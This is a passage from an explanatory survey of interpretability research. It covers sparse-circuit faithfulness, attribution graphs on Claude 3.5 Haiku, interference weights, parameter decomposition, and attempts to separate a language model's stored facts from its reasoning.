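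Another commenter had seen similar failures in work on decomposing the weights of ordinary models. If two discarded parts contribute +4 and −4 to an answer, removing both changes nothing, so a circuit without them looks complete. The commenter's solution is to let an adversary choose which discarded parts to ablate, and to accept a circuit only if it still works under the worst choice. Removing just one of the two parts would change the answer and show that the circuit is incomplete. The adversary must make the same choice for a whole batch of texts, since otherwise it could exploit random noise to break even a faithful circuit.

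The criticism affects some of OpenAI's results more than others. The errors on nested lists appeared in the complete model, so the account of bracket counting doesn't depend on pruning alone. Activation patching and the test of the constant query also support the description of string closing. The one-sixteenth figure is less secure because it is based on pruned circuits for all 20 tasks, and nobody checked most of those circuits by hand. If faithful circuits need more nodes, the advantage of sparse models could be larger or smaller. Drori says his results are evidence against the pruning method, not against training sparse models.

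Gao and colleagues had already conceded that their circuits don't meet the strictest test of faithfulness. The test requires, first, that any two activations an explanation treats as equivalent be interchangeable and, second, that replacing a supposedly irrelevant activation with its value on any other text make no difference. Their circuits meet the first requirement only on some tasks, and freezing a node at one average value is a weaker test than the second. They also warn that when two prompts use the same variable name, swapping activations between them can't reveal the parts that copy the name.

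### Explaining one weight at a time

One can avoid pruning by picking a weight at random and asking what it does in all the text the model might see. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, did this for OpenAI's sparse model, one of Drori's sparse models, and two dense models, Drori's and Pythia-70m. At an earlier stage of the work, their standard, as quoted by Neuronpedia, was whether one can write a short Python function that predicts when a weight matters.

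Their procedure is automatic. It sets one MLP weight to zero and finds the tokens at which the model's predictions change most. It gives these tokens and their surroundings to a large language model, which writes 100 candidate functions. Each function takes a text and a position and returns true or false. To score one, the procedure compares the model's loss under four conditions:

- L₀, with the weight in place everywhere
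- L₁, with the weight removed everywhere
- L_f, with the weight in place only where the function is true
- L_not, with the weight in place only where the function is false

recovery = 1 − (L_f − L₀) ÷ (L₁ − L₀)

inverse = 1 − (L_not − L₀) ÷ (L₁ − L₀)

score = the smaller of recovery and 1 − inverse

Suppose removing a weight everywhere raises the loss by 10 units. Keeping it only where the function is true leaves a rise of 1 unit, so recovery is 0.9. Keeping it only where the function is false leaves a rise of 8.5 units, so recovery for the inverse function is 0.15. The score is 0.85, which passes the threshold of 0.75. A function that was always true would have perfect recovery but explain nothing, so the procedure rejects any function that is true at more than half of all positions.

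The best of 100 candidates may fit one text by luck. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim therefore tested each selected function on new text, first on one sample and then on ten others. In the strictest test, the average score over the ten samples had to pass reliably:

| Model | Passed on the original text | Passed on one new sample | Passed reliably on ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
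| Drori's sparse model | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

All these percentages are shares of the nonzero weights. The abstract gives a higher range, 12% to 31%, which doesn't match any of these columns and isn't explained in the paper. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, another version of the study, gives 17% to 35% for sparse models and 5% to 9% for dense ones, based on one new sample. The reliable rates are the better guide, since most of the dense models' apparent successes disappear when the text changes. Lasting differences between weights accounted for about 85% to 90% of the variation in scores in the sparse models, but less than half in Pythia-70m.

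Sparse models had the advantage no matter which of four language models wrote the functions, although using a stronger one raised the rates by up to about 30 percentage points. Weights with larger effects were also easier to explain. About a quarter of the sparse models' most influential weights passed the strictest test.

Some of the explanations add detail that a description of the whole neuron would miss. One neuron in OpenAI's model is active on numbers. Each of its nine input weights has its own explanation, and some respond to numbers of one, two or three digits. In Drori's sparse model, one neuron seems to detect verbs of speech such as "said" and "whispered". Some of its weights respond to those verbs, but others lower its activation on "thought" and "believed", and several respond to commas and full stops.

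Even in OpenAI's model, 85% of the nonzero weights failed the strictest test. Some may have had a clear purpose that a short function couldn't express. One weight in the string-closing circuit scored −0.98 when the function's input was only the current token, but 0.83 when the input also included the previous eight, because a quotation mark alone doesn't show whether it opens or closes a string. Short functions also can't easily detect that a phrase refers to a person. And even a perfect function describes only when a weight matters, not what it computes, so it explains less than the three steps of bracket counting do.

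### A sparse core and a dense table

Drori writes that his training follows OpenAI's almost exactly, with a few changes, and that he trained his sparse models with bridges to a dense one. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim describe Drori's sparse model as a sparse reasoning core with a dense output head, and say that this balances capability and sparsity better than making everything sparse. Such a model would resemble the proposal, with reasoning in one part and stored knowledge in another, but Drori's post doesn't describe this design or make this comparison.

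The description may refer to a feature of OpenAI's own models. Gao and colleagues added a dense table with a row for each possible current token and a column for each possible next token. The model looks up the current token's row and adds it to the final scores. With a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens, the table has about 4.2 million entries. It stores how often one token follows another. Adding it improved the models' predictions and left more of the sparse attention and MLP weights for other computations.

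The table is dense but easy to read, because each entry is just the amount by which one token raises or lowers the score of a possible next token. A large store of information needn't make a model harder to explain if it is kept separate from the rest of the model and always used in the same way. Han and colleagues want an external memory to do something similar for facts. But the table holds only the simplest statistics of Python code, and Gao and colleagues report how it affects prediction, not how it affects the size of the circuits in the rest of the model. Training the same sparse model with and without the table, then comparing circuits that pass a stricter test than pruning, would show whether moving stored information out of the network simplifies the remaining computation.

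## Ordinary language models: tracing features and decomposing weights

OpenAI's sparse models are easier to explain because OpenAI restricted their connections during training. The language models that people use have no such restriction, and they keep everything they have learned about the world. Researchers mainly study them either by rewriting their activations as features and tracing how the features affect one another, or by splitting their weights into simpler parts. Anthropic used the first approach on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from October 2024.

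### A replacement for the MLPs

Anthropic published this work in March 2025 as two papers. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) explains the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) uses it to study Claude 3.5 Haiku.

The method relies on transcoders, which Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) had already used to look for circuits. A transcoder is a network trained to reproduce an MLP's output from its input. It has many more units than the MLP has neurons, but only a few are active at once, and these often correspond to features that people can recognise. A sparse autoencoder reconstructs the activations at one point in the model, whereas a transcoder replaces the MLP's computation, so researchers can follow the effect of one feature on another without going through neurons that each mix several features.

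Anthropic used a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. If x_ℓ is the stream at layer ℓ, the feature activations a_ℓ and the imitated MLP output ŷ_ℓ are

a_ℓ = JumpReLU(E_ℓ x_ℓ)

ŷ_ℓ = D_{1→ℓ} a_1 + D_{2→ℓ} a_2 + … + D_{ℓ→ℓ} a_ℓ

The matrices E and D contain the transcoder's own weights, and JumpReLU sets any number below a threshold to zero. Training minimises the squared difference between ŷ_ℓ and the real MLP output plus a penalty that keeps most features inactive. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active at each token. Its normalised reconstruction error was 21.7%.

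Substituting the transcoder for the MLPs gives a replacement model. Ameisen and colleagues tested this on a smaller research model with 18 layers, and the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of prompts. The test was fairly hard because it included only prompts where the original model predicted the correct token with less than 80% confidence.

To study one prompt, the researchers add the difference between the transcoder's output and the real MLPs' output back into the replacement model as "error nodes", which have no interpretation. They also hold the attention patterns and the rescaling operation at their values from the original model. These corrections guarantee that the replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, so the match is not evidence that the two models compute the output in the same way.

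With the attention patterns and rescaling fixed, one feature's effect on another is a simple product:

effect = activation of the first feature × weight between the two

If a feature has an activation of 3 and its weight to a second feature is 0.5, it adds 1.5 to the second feature's input. The sum of all such effects determines whether the second feature becomes active. An attribution graph shows these effects for one prompt. Its nodes are the input tokens, active features, error nodes and possible outputs. A full graph can have millions of connections, so an automatic procedure removes the least influential parts. The smaller graph typically has a tenth of the nodes and accounts for about 20% less of the behaviour. It can still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections, so researchers group similar features by hand to make a diagram people can follow.

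### From Dallas to Austin

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might have memorised a similar sentence, or it might first identify the state and then its capital. Lindsey and colleagues found a path through the graph that does the latter:

1. Features for Dallas activate features for Texas.
2. Features for the word "capital" activate features that raise the scores of capital cities in general.
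3. Together, these activate features that raise the score of "Austin".

The graph also contains a shortcut from Dallas to Austin, which operates alongside the two-step path. To find out whether the two-step path exists in the original model, the researchers changed the features' activations there:

| Change | Effect on the answer |
|---|---|
| Suppress the Dallas features | The model names other state capitals |
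| Suppress the features for naming a capital | The model names something that isn't a capital |
| Suppress the Texas features and activate the California ones | The model answers "Sacramento" |

The researchers took the California features from the same question about Oakland. The last change is the most informative because the prompt still contained "Dallas". If the model had only matched Dallas directly to Austin, replacing the Texas features with California features would not have produced California's capital. Similar swaps worked for some places that aren't American states, but they had to make the new features stronger than usual.

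This is an unusually clear case of a large model combining two facts. The second step also seems to work no matter which state the model has identified or how it did so, so part of the reasoning is separate from the fact about Dallas. But the graph represents each fact as a connection between features, and doesn't show how the original MLP weights store the fact that Dallas is in Texas.

### Adding 36 and 59

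Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two-digit numbers along parallel paths. For 36 + 59, one path estimates the size of the answer, combining "near 36" and "near 60" into "near 92". Another determines that the sum ends in 5 because the two numbers end in 6 and 9. The model combines the two results to get 95. This broadly agrees with the collection of heuristics that Nikankin and colleagues found in open models.

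The path for the last digit contains features that work like entries in an addition table. One is active when the first number ends in 6 and the second in 9. Ameisen and colleagues explain why the model needs this intermediate step. A feature adds up its inputs and becomes active if the total exceeds a threshold. Suppose a single feature represented "the sum is 5" by being active for both 1+4 and 2+3. The inputs from 1+4 and 2+3 have the same combined total as those from 1+3 and 2+4, because both pairs use the same four digits. If the totals for 1+4 and 2+3 both exceed the threshold, the total for 1+3 or 2+4 must exceed it too, so the feature would also be active for a sum of 4 or 6. A separate feature for each combination of digits avoids this problem.

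The model uses the feature for 6 and 9 in text that doesn't look like arithmetic. One example is a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, in which the model has to predict the year. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature for 6 and 9 with the one for 9 and 9, the model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. The graph doesn't show what makes the model add when it reads a citation. As with the neurons that Llama 3.1 8B uses for months and weekdays, the arithmetic is easier to explain than what triggers it.

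When the researchers asked the model how it had added the numbers, it described the method children learn at school, adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1. Its graph contained no such procedure. A model learns to explain arithmetic from the explanations in its training data, and these needn't match how it does arithmetic.

The graphs also showed some planning. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model wrote the next line. These features affected the words leading up to the rhyme as well as the rhyme itself. In 25 other poems, the researchers activated features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and the model ended the next line with the chosen word 70% of the time. Ye and colleagues' probes had found signs of planning in small models, but these interventions also show that the model uses the plan.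 The researchers found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, though the transcoder may have missed some.

### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from this quarter, and the researchers estimate that even these explanations cover only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Several other organisations, including EleutherAI and Google DeepMind, have helped replicate and extend the work, according to Neuronpedia.

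The method's largest known gap is that it doesn't explain attention patterns. It holds them fixed, so a graph can show what information a head moved between positions, but not why the head attended there. For an induction head processing A B C A B, the graph would show that the model copied the token C to the end. It would not show how the head found the position after the first B, which is what makes it an induction head.

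One of Anthropic's own examples has this problem. The researchers asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and found that it used many of the same features in all three languages. Features for "small" and "opposite" led to features for "large", and other features selected the language of the answer. But in the French version, the connection between "opposite" and "large" seems to work by changing where attention heads attend, so the method can't show the most important step in the explanation.

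The languages also shared more features in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model. This fits the research Goedecke cited on larger models having better abstractions, and it is a reason to doubt that a very small model could reason as well after losing its facts. But this compares only two models, and neither had been trained without facts.

A graph may also describe the wrong path. *Cross layer transcoders are incentivized to learn unfaithful circuits* tests the method on an artificial network that computes logical functions in a known series of steps. A cross-layer transcoder could replace several steps with a sum of single steps and still produce the right output. It can do this because an early feature can write directly to a later layer's output, bypassing the intermediate result that the real network uses there. The usual penalty on active features can encourage this, since skipping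 the intermediate result means fewer features are active. The post also gives preliminary evidence that cross-layer transcoders and ordinary ones sometimes suggest very different circuits for the same behaviour in real language models.

In the Dallas example, this casts more doubt on the shortcut than on the two-step path. The transcoder could have created an apparent shortcut by skipping the step through Texas. But if the path through Texas were false, it would be harder to explain how the researchers used it to change the answer to Sacramento.

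### Weights that help and weights that interfere

An attribution graph applies to one prompt. A general account would need the connections between features on any prompt, which researchers can calculate from the weights. The direct connection between two features, called a virtual weight, is the dot product of the vector that the first feature writes to the residual stream and the vector that the second feature uses to read from it.

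Superposition makes these weights misleading. In the earlier example of three features sharing two neurons, multiplying the directions for features 1 and 2 gives −½, so a virtual weight of −½ would connect them even if the connection were useless. With millions of features sharing one residual stream, nearly every feature has some connection to every other. Researchers call the useless or harmful connections interference weights.

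Ameisen and colleagues had this problem with a feature in their 18-layer model that raises the scores of names of games. Many of its strongest virtual weights led to features with no apparent relation to games. Accounting for how often the features are active together gave a clearer picture, but handles inhibition badly. Looking only at features active on addition problems also helped, and most of the remaining connections made sense. Neither approach showed whether the discarded weights were useless to the model.

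Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, tested this directly. They trained a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million weights on English text and computer code. They left out the rescaling operation, so the virtual weights are exact products of the model's matrices. Then they replaced the MLP with a transcoder and calculated every virtual weight between tokens, positions, features and output scores, about 331 million in total.

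One example shows how confusing these weights can be. The model has to complete ACETYLCHOLINE after the token "IN", so the correct next token is "E". Three paths contribute to the score of each possible next token. The direct path from the current token scores "Mrs" highest, the attention path scores "ely" highest, and the MLP path scores "ATION" highest. "E" has the highest total because it is the only token that all three paths score fairly highly. The largest virtual weight from "IN" to the output is for "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data.

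To separate useful weights from interference, Turner and colleagues measured two things. A weight's helpfulness is how much the model's average loss rises without it, so a harmful weight has a negative value. Its effectiveness is how much it changes the model's predictions, whether for better or worse:

effectiveness = ½ × average variance of the weight's contributions to the scores

The variance counts each possible next token in proportion to the probability the model assigns it. For example, suppose a weight adds 2 to the score of a single token. Where that token has a probability of 50%, the formula gives 0.5. Where it has a probability of 0.01%, the formula gives only about 0.0002. This explains how the weight from "IN" to "utions" can be large but do little damage, since other paths keep the probability of "utions" very low. Its effectiveness was about a thousandth that of the most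 effective weights from "IN".

Sorting by effectiveness often made the connections easier to interpret. After sorting, the top weights from "IN" led to plausible endings in capital letters, with "E" second. But large virtual weights aren't always misleading. For a feature that responds to Chinese text, the largest already led to parts of Chinese characters and were helpful, whereas for a feature that responds to French word endings, some of the largest led to Arabic script.

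Across the model, nearly all of the most effective weights were helpful, while those of moderate effectiveness were a mix of helpful and harmful. Removing the least effective 70% of virtual weights raised the loss by only about 0.01, and removing 85% raised it by less than 0.1. But the remaining 15% of the 331 million virtual weights is still about 50 million, or 17 times the number of weights in the original model.

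Selecting weights by how much they help the model doesn't reduce the number enough either. Nearly half of the virtual weights in a random sample helped on average, although many helped very little. Turner and colleagues estimate that 2.4% of the weights account for 90% of the total benefit, but that would still leave about 8 million connections to explain in a single-layer model. They suspect that better features would shorten the list. For instance, if the model treats whole groups of tokens alike, one connection between groups could replace thousands between tokens.

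Interference can therefore occur in a network without billions of weights or a large store of facts, so a small reasoning model could easily have it too.

### Splitting the weights into components

Parameter decomposition divides up the weights instead of replacing the MLPs with another network. It starts from the observation that a model doesn't need all its weights for every input, even if no individual weight is zero. A small matrix shows how this can be true:

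W = first row (3, 1), second row (1, 3)

It is the sum of two simpler matrices:

- component 1: first row (2, 2), second row (2, 2)
- component 2: first row (1, −1), second row (−1, 1)

For the input (1, 1), component 1 gives (4, 4) and component 2 gives (0, 0), so removing component 2 would not change the output. For the input (1, −1), component 1 gives (0, 0) and component 2 gives (2, −2). Setting any of the four original weights to zero would change the output for both inputs, but each input needs only one of the two components.

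*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition, which finds such components automatically. The components must add up to the model's weights, each input should need as few of them as possible, and each should be as simple as possible. The method was impractical for large models because every component was as large as the model itself. It was also very sensitive to its settings.

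Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, developed a cheaper version. It writes each matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces, called subcomponents:

W ≈ u_1 v_1ᵀ + u_2 v_2ᵀ + u_3 v_3ᵀ + …

A subcomponent measures how much of one pattern, v, is present in the activations and writes a corresponding amount of another pattern, u. A matrix can have more subcomponents than it has rows or columns, so the method can separate mechanisms in superposition. A second network estimates how important each subcomponent is at each token, on a scale from 0 to 1. Random partial ablations then test whether the subcomponents rated unimportant make no difference. Researchers later used this type of decomposition on a small transformer trained to do an artificial version of the A B C task, and the decomposition identified the induction heads. The mechanism was already known, so this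 was a good check on the method.

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, were the first to apply parameter decomposition to a complete language model. The model has four layers and 67 million weights, and it seems to be the largest decomposed this way so far. They trained it on ordinary text and decomposed its 24 attention and MLP matrices, but not its embeddings. They also made the test of importance much stricter by using an adversary. If a subcomponent's estimated importance is g, the adversary can multiply that subcomponent by any number between g and 1, so it can weaken or remove a subcomponent with an importance of 0 but can't change one with an importance of 1. The adversary tries to change the model's output as much as possible, and training adjusts the decomposition until this becomes difficult.

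A commenter recommended this kind of test for Drori's pruned circuits. It forces the method to count two subcomponents as important even if their effects cancel out.

A further penalty discourages subcomponents that are important too often. Bushnaq and colleagues explain the need for it with an artificial network that fits 64 simple circuits into layers of 21 neurons and uses only one circuit at a time. The circuits form eight groups, and the circuits in each group still sum to a rank-one matrix. Without the penalty, nothing in the method would favor dividing the eight groups into 64 separate circuits.

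In the four-layer model, the decomposition used about 10,000 subcomponents, with an average of 205 important at each token. Many subcomponents are active on recognisable types of text. They can also explain attention, which attribution graphs leave out. In the second layer, for example, a subcomponent of the query matrix responds to certain forms of verbs like "to be". Combined with a subcomponent of the key matrix, it detects "it" followed by such a verb. This computation may be spread over several attention heads, so someone who studied the heads one at a time could miss it. Bushnaq and colleagues also used the subcomponents to edit the weights by hand and change how the model predicts words for emotions.

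How well the decomposition reproduces the model depends on which subcomponents one keeps:

| What is kept | Loss | Equivalent share of the original training |
|---|---|---|
| The original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82% |
| Important ones, with the rest randomly weakened | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only those with an importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |

The last column gives the point in training at which the original model predicted text equally well. With only the important subcomponents, the decomposed model does about as well as the original did after 12% of its training. Small improvements late in training take a lot of computation, so the difference looks larger by this measure than by loss. But an explanation based on 205 subcomponents per token still leaves out something the model uses.

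In the adversarial test, the decomposition withstood 20 rounds of optimisation fairly well, but by 160 rounds the adversary could make the output almost unrelated to the original. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete resistance wouldn't necessarily be desirable, but nobody has established how much resistance a faithful explanation should have.

The announcement post, *Interpreting language model parameters*, says the approach is more or less ready for larger models. A comment on the LessWrong copy of the post points out that the method would probably have trouble separating circuits that the model uses on every token, because it tells mechanisms apart by which inputs need them.

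This could be a particular problem for minimal reasoning models. Stored facts are easy to separate this way because the model needs each one only occasionally. It may use general reasoning steps much more often, and a model without facts would consist largely of such steps. Removing the facts would then shorten the list of components but leave the ones that are hardest to tell apart. Researchers could test this by decomposing two models of the same size, one trained with many facts and one with few, and comparing how many subcomponents each needs in total and at each token.

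### Sparse factors for an existing model

Sparse Weight Decomposition, which Yan and colleagues introduced in 2026, aims to give an ordinary model some of the advantages of OpenAI's sparse ones. It approximates a matrix W as a product of two matrices that are mostly zeros:

W ≈ A B

Each column of A and the matching row of B form a unit, which reads from a few of W's inputs and writes to a few of its outputs. Suppose W has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, and the product uses 1,000 units. If A and B were dense, each unit would have 2,000 connections. If A and B have half a million nonzero entries in total, each unit has 500 connections on average.

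The procedure alternates between adjusting A and adjusting B, keeping the number of nonzero entries fixed. It fits the output of W on a sample of real activations, so errors can be larger on inputs the model rarely receives. It doesn't train a separate network, and Yan and colleagues needed less than 1% as much data as for transcoders of similar accuracy. The resulting circuits also had fewer connections for the same sufficiency and necessity. Two dense factorisations that reproduced W exactly gave larger circuits, so the advantage comes from the sparse connections and not just from splitting the matrix in two.

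Yan and colleagues replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 small at once, but the small errors in each layer added up, and the loss was 3.90. Further training of the nonzero entries lowered it to 3.44. A model trained to be sparse from the start, with about the same number of nonzero weights, had a loss of 3.45 and needed about 140 times as much text. On two of four tasks, removing the selected circuit from the sparse model did almost no damage, whereas removing the one selected in the decomposed GPT-2 did damage, as expected.

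The comparison is less favourable to the new method than it appears. Yan and colleagues trained the sparse model themselves, on less than a tenth as much text as OpenAI used and without sparse activations. They also gave the decomposed GPT-2 extra training, which trained it to predict text rather than to match the original model. It may have learned new ways to make the same predictions, in which case its circuits would explain the retrained model better than the original.

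Yan and colleagues have applied the method to larger models only in part. In Qwen3.5-27B, which has 27 billion weights, they replaced a single matrix. They inspected six units of a GPT-2 circuit for comparing numbers, and four seemed to respond to numbers, quantities or measurements. They also acknowledge that a matrix has many possible sparse factorisations, so different settings could produce different units and circuits.

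### Whether there is a short description to find

In their 2025 commentary for AI Frontiers, Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott doubt that methods like these will lead to a full explanation. As Yan and colleagues put it, the concern is that a large nonlinear model may have no compact mechanistic description that people could understand. Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer a top-down approach, which starts with a model's overall behaviour and representations. Yan and colleagues accept that their results don't resolve the objection. They recommend using their method alongside studies of behaviour and representations, and say it can't be used to certify that a model is safe.

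Anthropic's researchers compare their work to biology. Evolution follows simple principles but has produced intricate organisms, and training produces intricate neural networks in a similar way. Neuronpedia's overview of the field, which has contributors from several companies, makes the same comparison. The comparison is a good reason to keep studying parts of a model even if nobody ever understands the whole. But it also supports much of what Hendrycks and Hiscott argue, because biologists don't have a short description of a living cell either.

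The results so far are consistent with the objection but don't prove it. Explaining one answer about Texas takes three steps once researchers have grouped the features and set aside the less important ones, but a complete list of useful connections in a one-layer model would have millions of entries. The list might be that long because the model is complicated or because researchers have chosen the wrong parts. The networks that multiply modulo a prime also looked complicated until someone reordered the numbers. Nobody has found an equally good reordering for a language model, but that doesn't show that none exists.

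## Attempts to separate stored facts from reasoning

If a language model is hard to explain partly because it stores so many facts, removing them should help, provided that its reasoning survives. Researchers have tried deleting memorised material from trained models and keeping facts out during training. Others have looked for a division between knowledge and reasoning inside unaltered models. These experiments mostly show how far the two can be separated, and even a successful separation wouldn't show that the remaining model is easier to explain.

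### Deleting what few inputs use

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, tried to remove memorised text from a finished model. They work at Goodfire, an interpretability company. Their method uses the curvature of the loss, which measures how badly the model's predictions suffer when its weights change. If one moves the weights of a trained model a small distance t in some direction, then roughly

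rise in loss ≈ ½ × curvature × t²

Earlier researchers had found that memorised examples have high curvature, meaning that a slight change to the weights stops the model from reproducing them. But each memorised example depends on different directions in the weights, so the curvature of those directions is low when averaged over many examples. Suppose a model has memorised 1,000 passages, and each depends on its own direction, which has a curvature of 100 for that passage and 0 for the others. Another direction helps with all the passages and has a curvature of 1 for each. On average, each single-passage direction has a curvature of 0.1, while the shared direction has a curvature of 1. Directions with low average curvature are therefore good candidates for removal.

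A model with billions of weights has far too many directions to measure exactly, so Merullo and colleagues approximated the curvature for one matrix at a time. They ran about 20 million tokens of text through the model. For each MLP matrix W, they recorded the incoming activations and the gradients at the output, which show how much a small change in each output would affect the loss. From the activations they calculated a set of input patterns v_j, each with a number μ_j for its strength in the data. From the gradients they calculated output patterns u_i, each with a number λ_i for its influence on the loss. The matrix is then a weighted sum of components that each read one pattern and write another, somewhat like the subcomponents in parameter decomposition:

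W = Σ C_ij u_i v_jᵀ

average curvature of component (i, j) ≈ λ_i × μ_j

They kept components in order of curvature, highest first, until these made up 60% of the total curvature, and deleted the rest. For example, if the λs are 4 and 1 and the μs are 3 and 1, the four components have curvatures of 12, 4, 3 and 1. The first makes up 60% of the total, so the procedure would delete the other three.

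Merullo and colleagues edited two of the three MLP matrices in each of layers 23 to 25 of OLMo-2 7B, a 32-layer language model with public training data. They chose these layers and the 60% threshold by testing many combinations on memorised text. To measure recitation, they gave the model 64 tokens of a passage it had memorised and checked whether it reproduced the next 48 exactly. For famous quotations, they checked the last eight tokens.

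| Test | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Reciting memorised training text | 99.9% | 3.4% |
| Reciting historical quotations | 99.9% | 16.1% |
| PopQA: facts from memory | 80.7% | 59.8% |
| TriviaQA: facts from memory | 78.0% | 64.8% |
| TriviaQA with a relevant article in the prompt | 76.0% | 72.0% |
| GSM8K: arithmetic word problems | 67.5% | 44.7% |
| Multi-step arithmetic | 29.2% | 11.6% |
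| Logical deduction with three objects | 56.4% | 60.8% |
| Boolean expressions | 76.4% | 81.2% |
| Formal fallacies | 54.0% | 52.0% |

The model lost nearly all its ability to recite memorised text and a substantial part of its factual recall, while its scores on logic hardly changed. It could still use facts from the prompt, as a minimal reasoning model would have to. But it kept most of its factual knowledge, and it predicted ordinary text less well, with loss rising by about 0.18. Merullo and colleagues also expect that further training could restore some of the memorised text.

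Removing recitation may not require curvature. A simpler edit, which used no data and deleted the smallest components of one layer's matrices, reduced recitation to 3.0% for training text and 17.5% for quotations. Merullo and colleagues don't report how that edit affected logic and arithmetic, so the curvature method might still preserve those abilities better.

The results were clearest in image classifiers, where the researchers knew exactly what the model had memorised. They gave 10% of the training images random labels, which a model can only memorise. After the edit, the model gave the false label to 3.5% of these images, down from 81.6%, and the true label to 66.5%, up from 10.5%. Accuracy on new images rose from 67.0% to 71.7%. Stronger weight decay during training usually sharpened the difference between shared and memorised directions. Weight decay also helped the modular addition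 networks replace memorised answers with an algorithm.

### Why arithmetic suffered too

The edited model could often still work out what to calculate. In one word problem, Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. Both versions of the model found 80 and 160 and wrote 20 + 80 + 160. The original model gave the total as 260, but the edited model gave 220.

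Merullo and colleagues suggest that the model may have memorised its sums, or may calculate them with a precise mechanism that it rarely uses for anything else. Average curvature can't distinguish these explanations, because it depends on how often the model uses a direction as well as how much each use matters. The 28 addition neurons that Feucht and colleagues found in Llama 3.1 8B are general within arithmetic. But most text contains no sums, so a similar mechanism in OLMo-2 could have an average curvature as low as that of a memorised passage.

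The edit did least damage to common kinds of facts. Recall of countries' largest cities hardly changed, whereas recall of companies' chief executives, one of the rarer kinds, fell by 78%. Comparing common and rare sums could therefore test whether the model had memorised its arithmetic. If it had, the edit should do less damage to sums that appear often in the training data than to equally difficult rare ones. If the model used an algorithm, it would be more likely to fail on both.

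Memorised sums would be one more kind of knowledge, which a minimal reasoning model could replace with a calculator. But if the edit removed an algorithm, it removed some of the reasoning that the model is meant to keep, perhaps along with other specialised methods. The score for counting the objects in a list fell from 62.4% to 39.6%, so the damage wasn't limited to written sums.

The gains in logic are also less impressive when examined. In the published example of an improvement, both versions of the model wrongly evaluate "False or not True" as true. The edited model then joins that to "False" with "and" instead of "or", which happens to give the right answer. Accidents like this could produce a few points' improvement on a benchmark. The more important result is that the logic scores didn't fall sharply.

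Merullo and colleagues didn't test whether the edited model was easier to explain. It has as many weights as before, and they edited only three layers. Their results suggest that an account of how the model solves logic problems could leave out most of the deleted components, much as a circuit leaves out parts that aren't needed for a task. But the researchers don't describe what the remaining components compute. The model also learned to reason while it still had its facts, so the experiment doesn't test Goedecke's doubt that a model could learn to reason without them.

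### Looking facts up instead of storing them

In *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025) tried to keep many facts out of a model from the start. They store specific knowledge, such as Napoleon's date of birth, in an external database. Common knowledge, such as the fact that people have mothers and birthplaces, stays in the weights because it is useful in many contexts.

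The database stores each fact in the form

(entity, relation) → value

so that "Napoleon" and "birth date" lead to "August 15th, 1769". To build it, Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4o mark up 1,000 documents with facts to look up, and used a smaller model to filter out unsuitable ones. They then trained another model on the filtered examples and had it mark up about 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia. This produced 54.6 million database entries and a version of the text with a lookup before each of those facts.

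The language model trains on this version to predict the next token, but its errors on the values returned by the database don't count towards the loss. Training therefore doesn't directly reward it for memorising those values, though it does learn to write the lookups and to continue the text using them. When the model later writes its own lookup, a program finds the closest match in the database and inserts the value into the text.

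Zhao and colleagues trained four of these models, with 124 million to 382 million weights. For each, they also trained an ordinary model with the same design on the same text, without lookups. The table gives the results for the largest pair, with Llama 2 7B for comparison. The first test measures how many of the claims in generated biographies are true, with a penalty for very short answers. In the second, the model completes a statement with a missing fact.

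| Model | Weights | Accuracy of biographies | Statements completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary twin | 382 million | 14.0% | 52.0% |
| Model with lookups | 382 million | 31.9% | 58.1% |
| The same model with the database turned off | 382 million | 12.8% | 38.5% |
| Llama 2 7B | 7 billion | 34.0% | 60.5% |

With its database, the small model came close to a Llama 2 model with 18 times as many weights, although Llama 2 was trained on much broader text than Wikipedia. The models with lookups also predicted text better than matching models without them, and did about as well on five tests of language understanding.

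The row without the database is the most informative about separation. Without it, the model still completed about three quarters as many statements as its twin on the second test. Some of these may have been good guesses, since a model can complete "is an Indian" with "actor" without knowing anything about the person. Zhao and colleagues accept that some factual knowledge remains in the weights. The database holds only simple facts about particular entities, and facts the marking procedure missed stay in the training text.

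Zhao and colleagues got more direct evidence by training models on facts about invented authors. An ordinary model's loss on these facts fell quickly, as it would if the model were memorising them, but with the modified training the loss stayed high. In another experiment, deleting the database entries for some of these authors made the model forget those facts immediately, with no loss of other abilities. A competing method, which removed the same facts by changing the weights, did some damage to those abilities.

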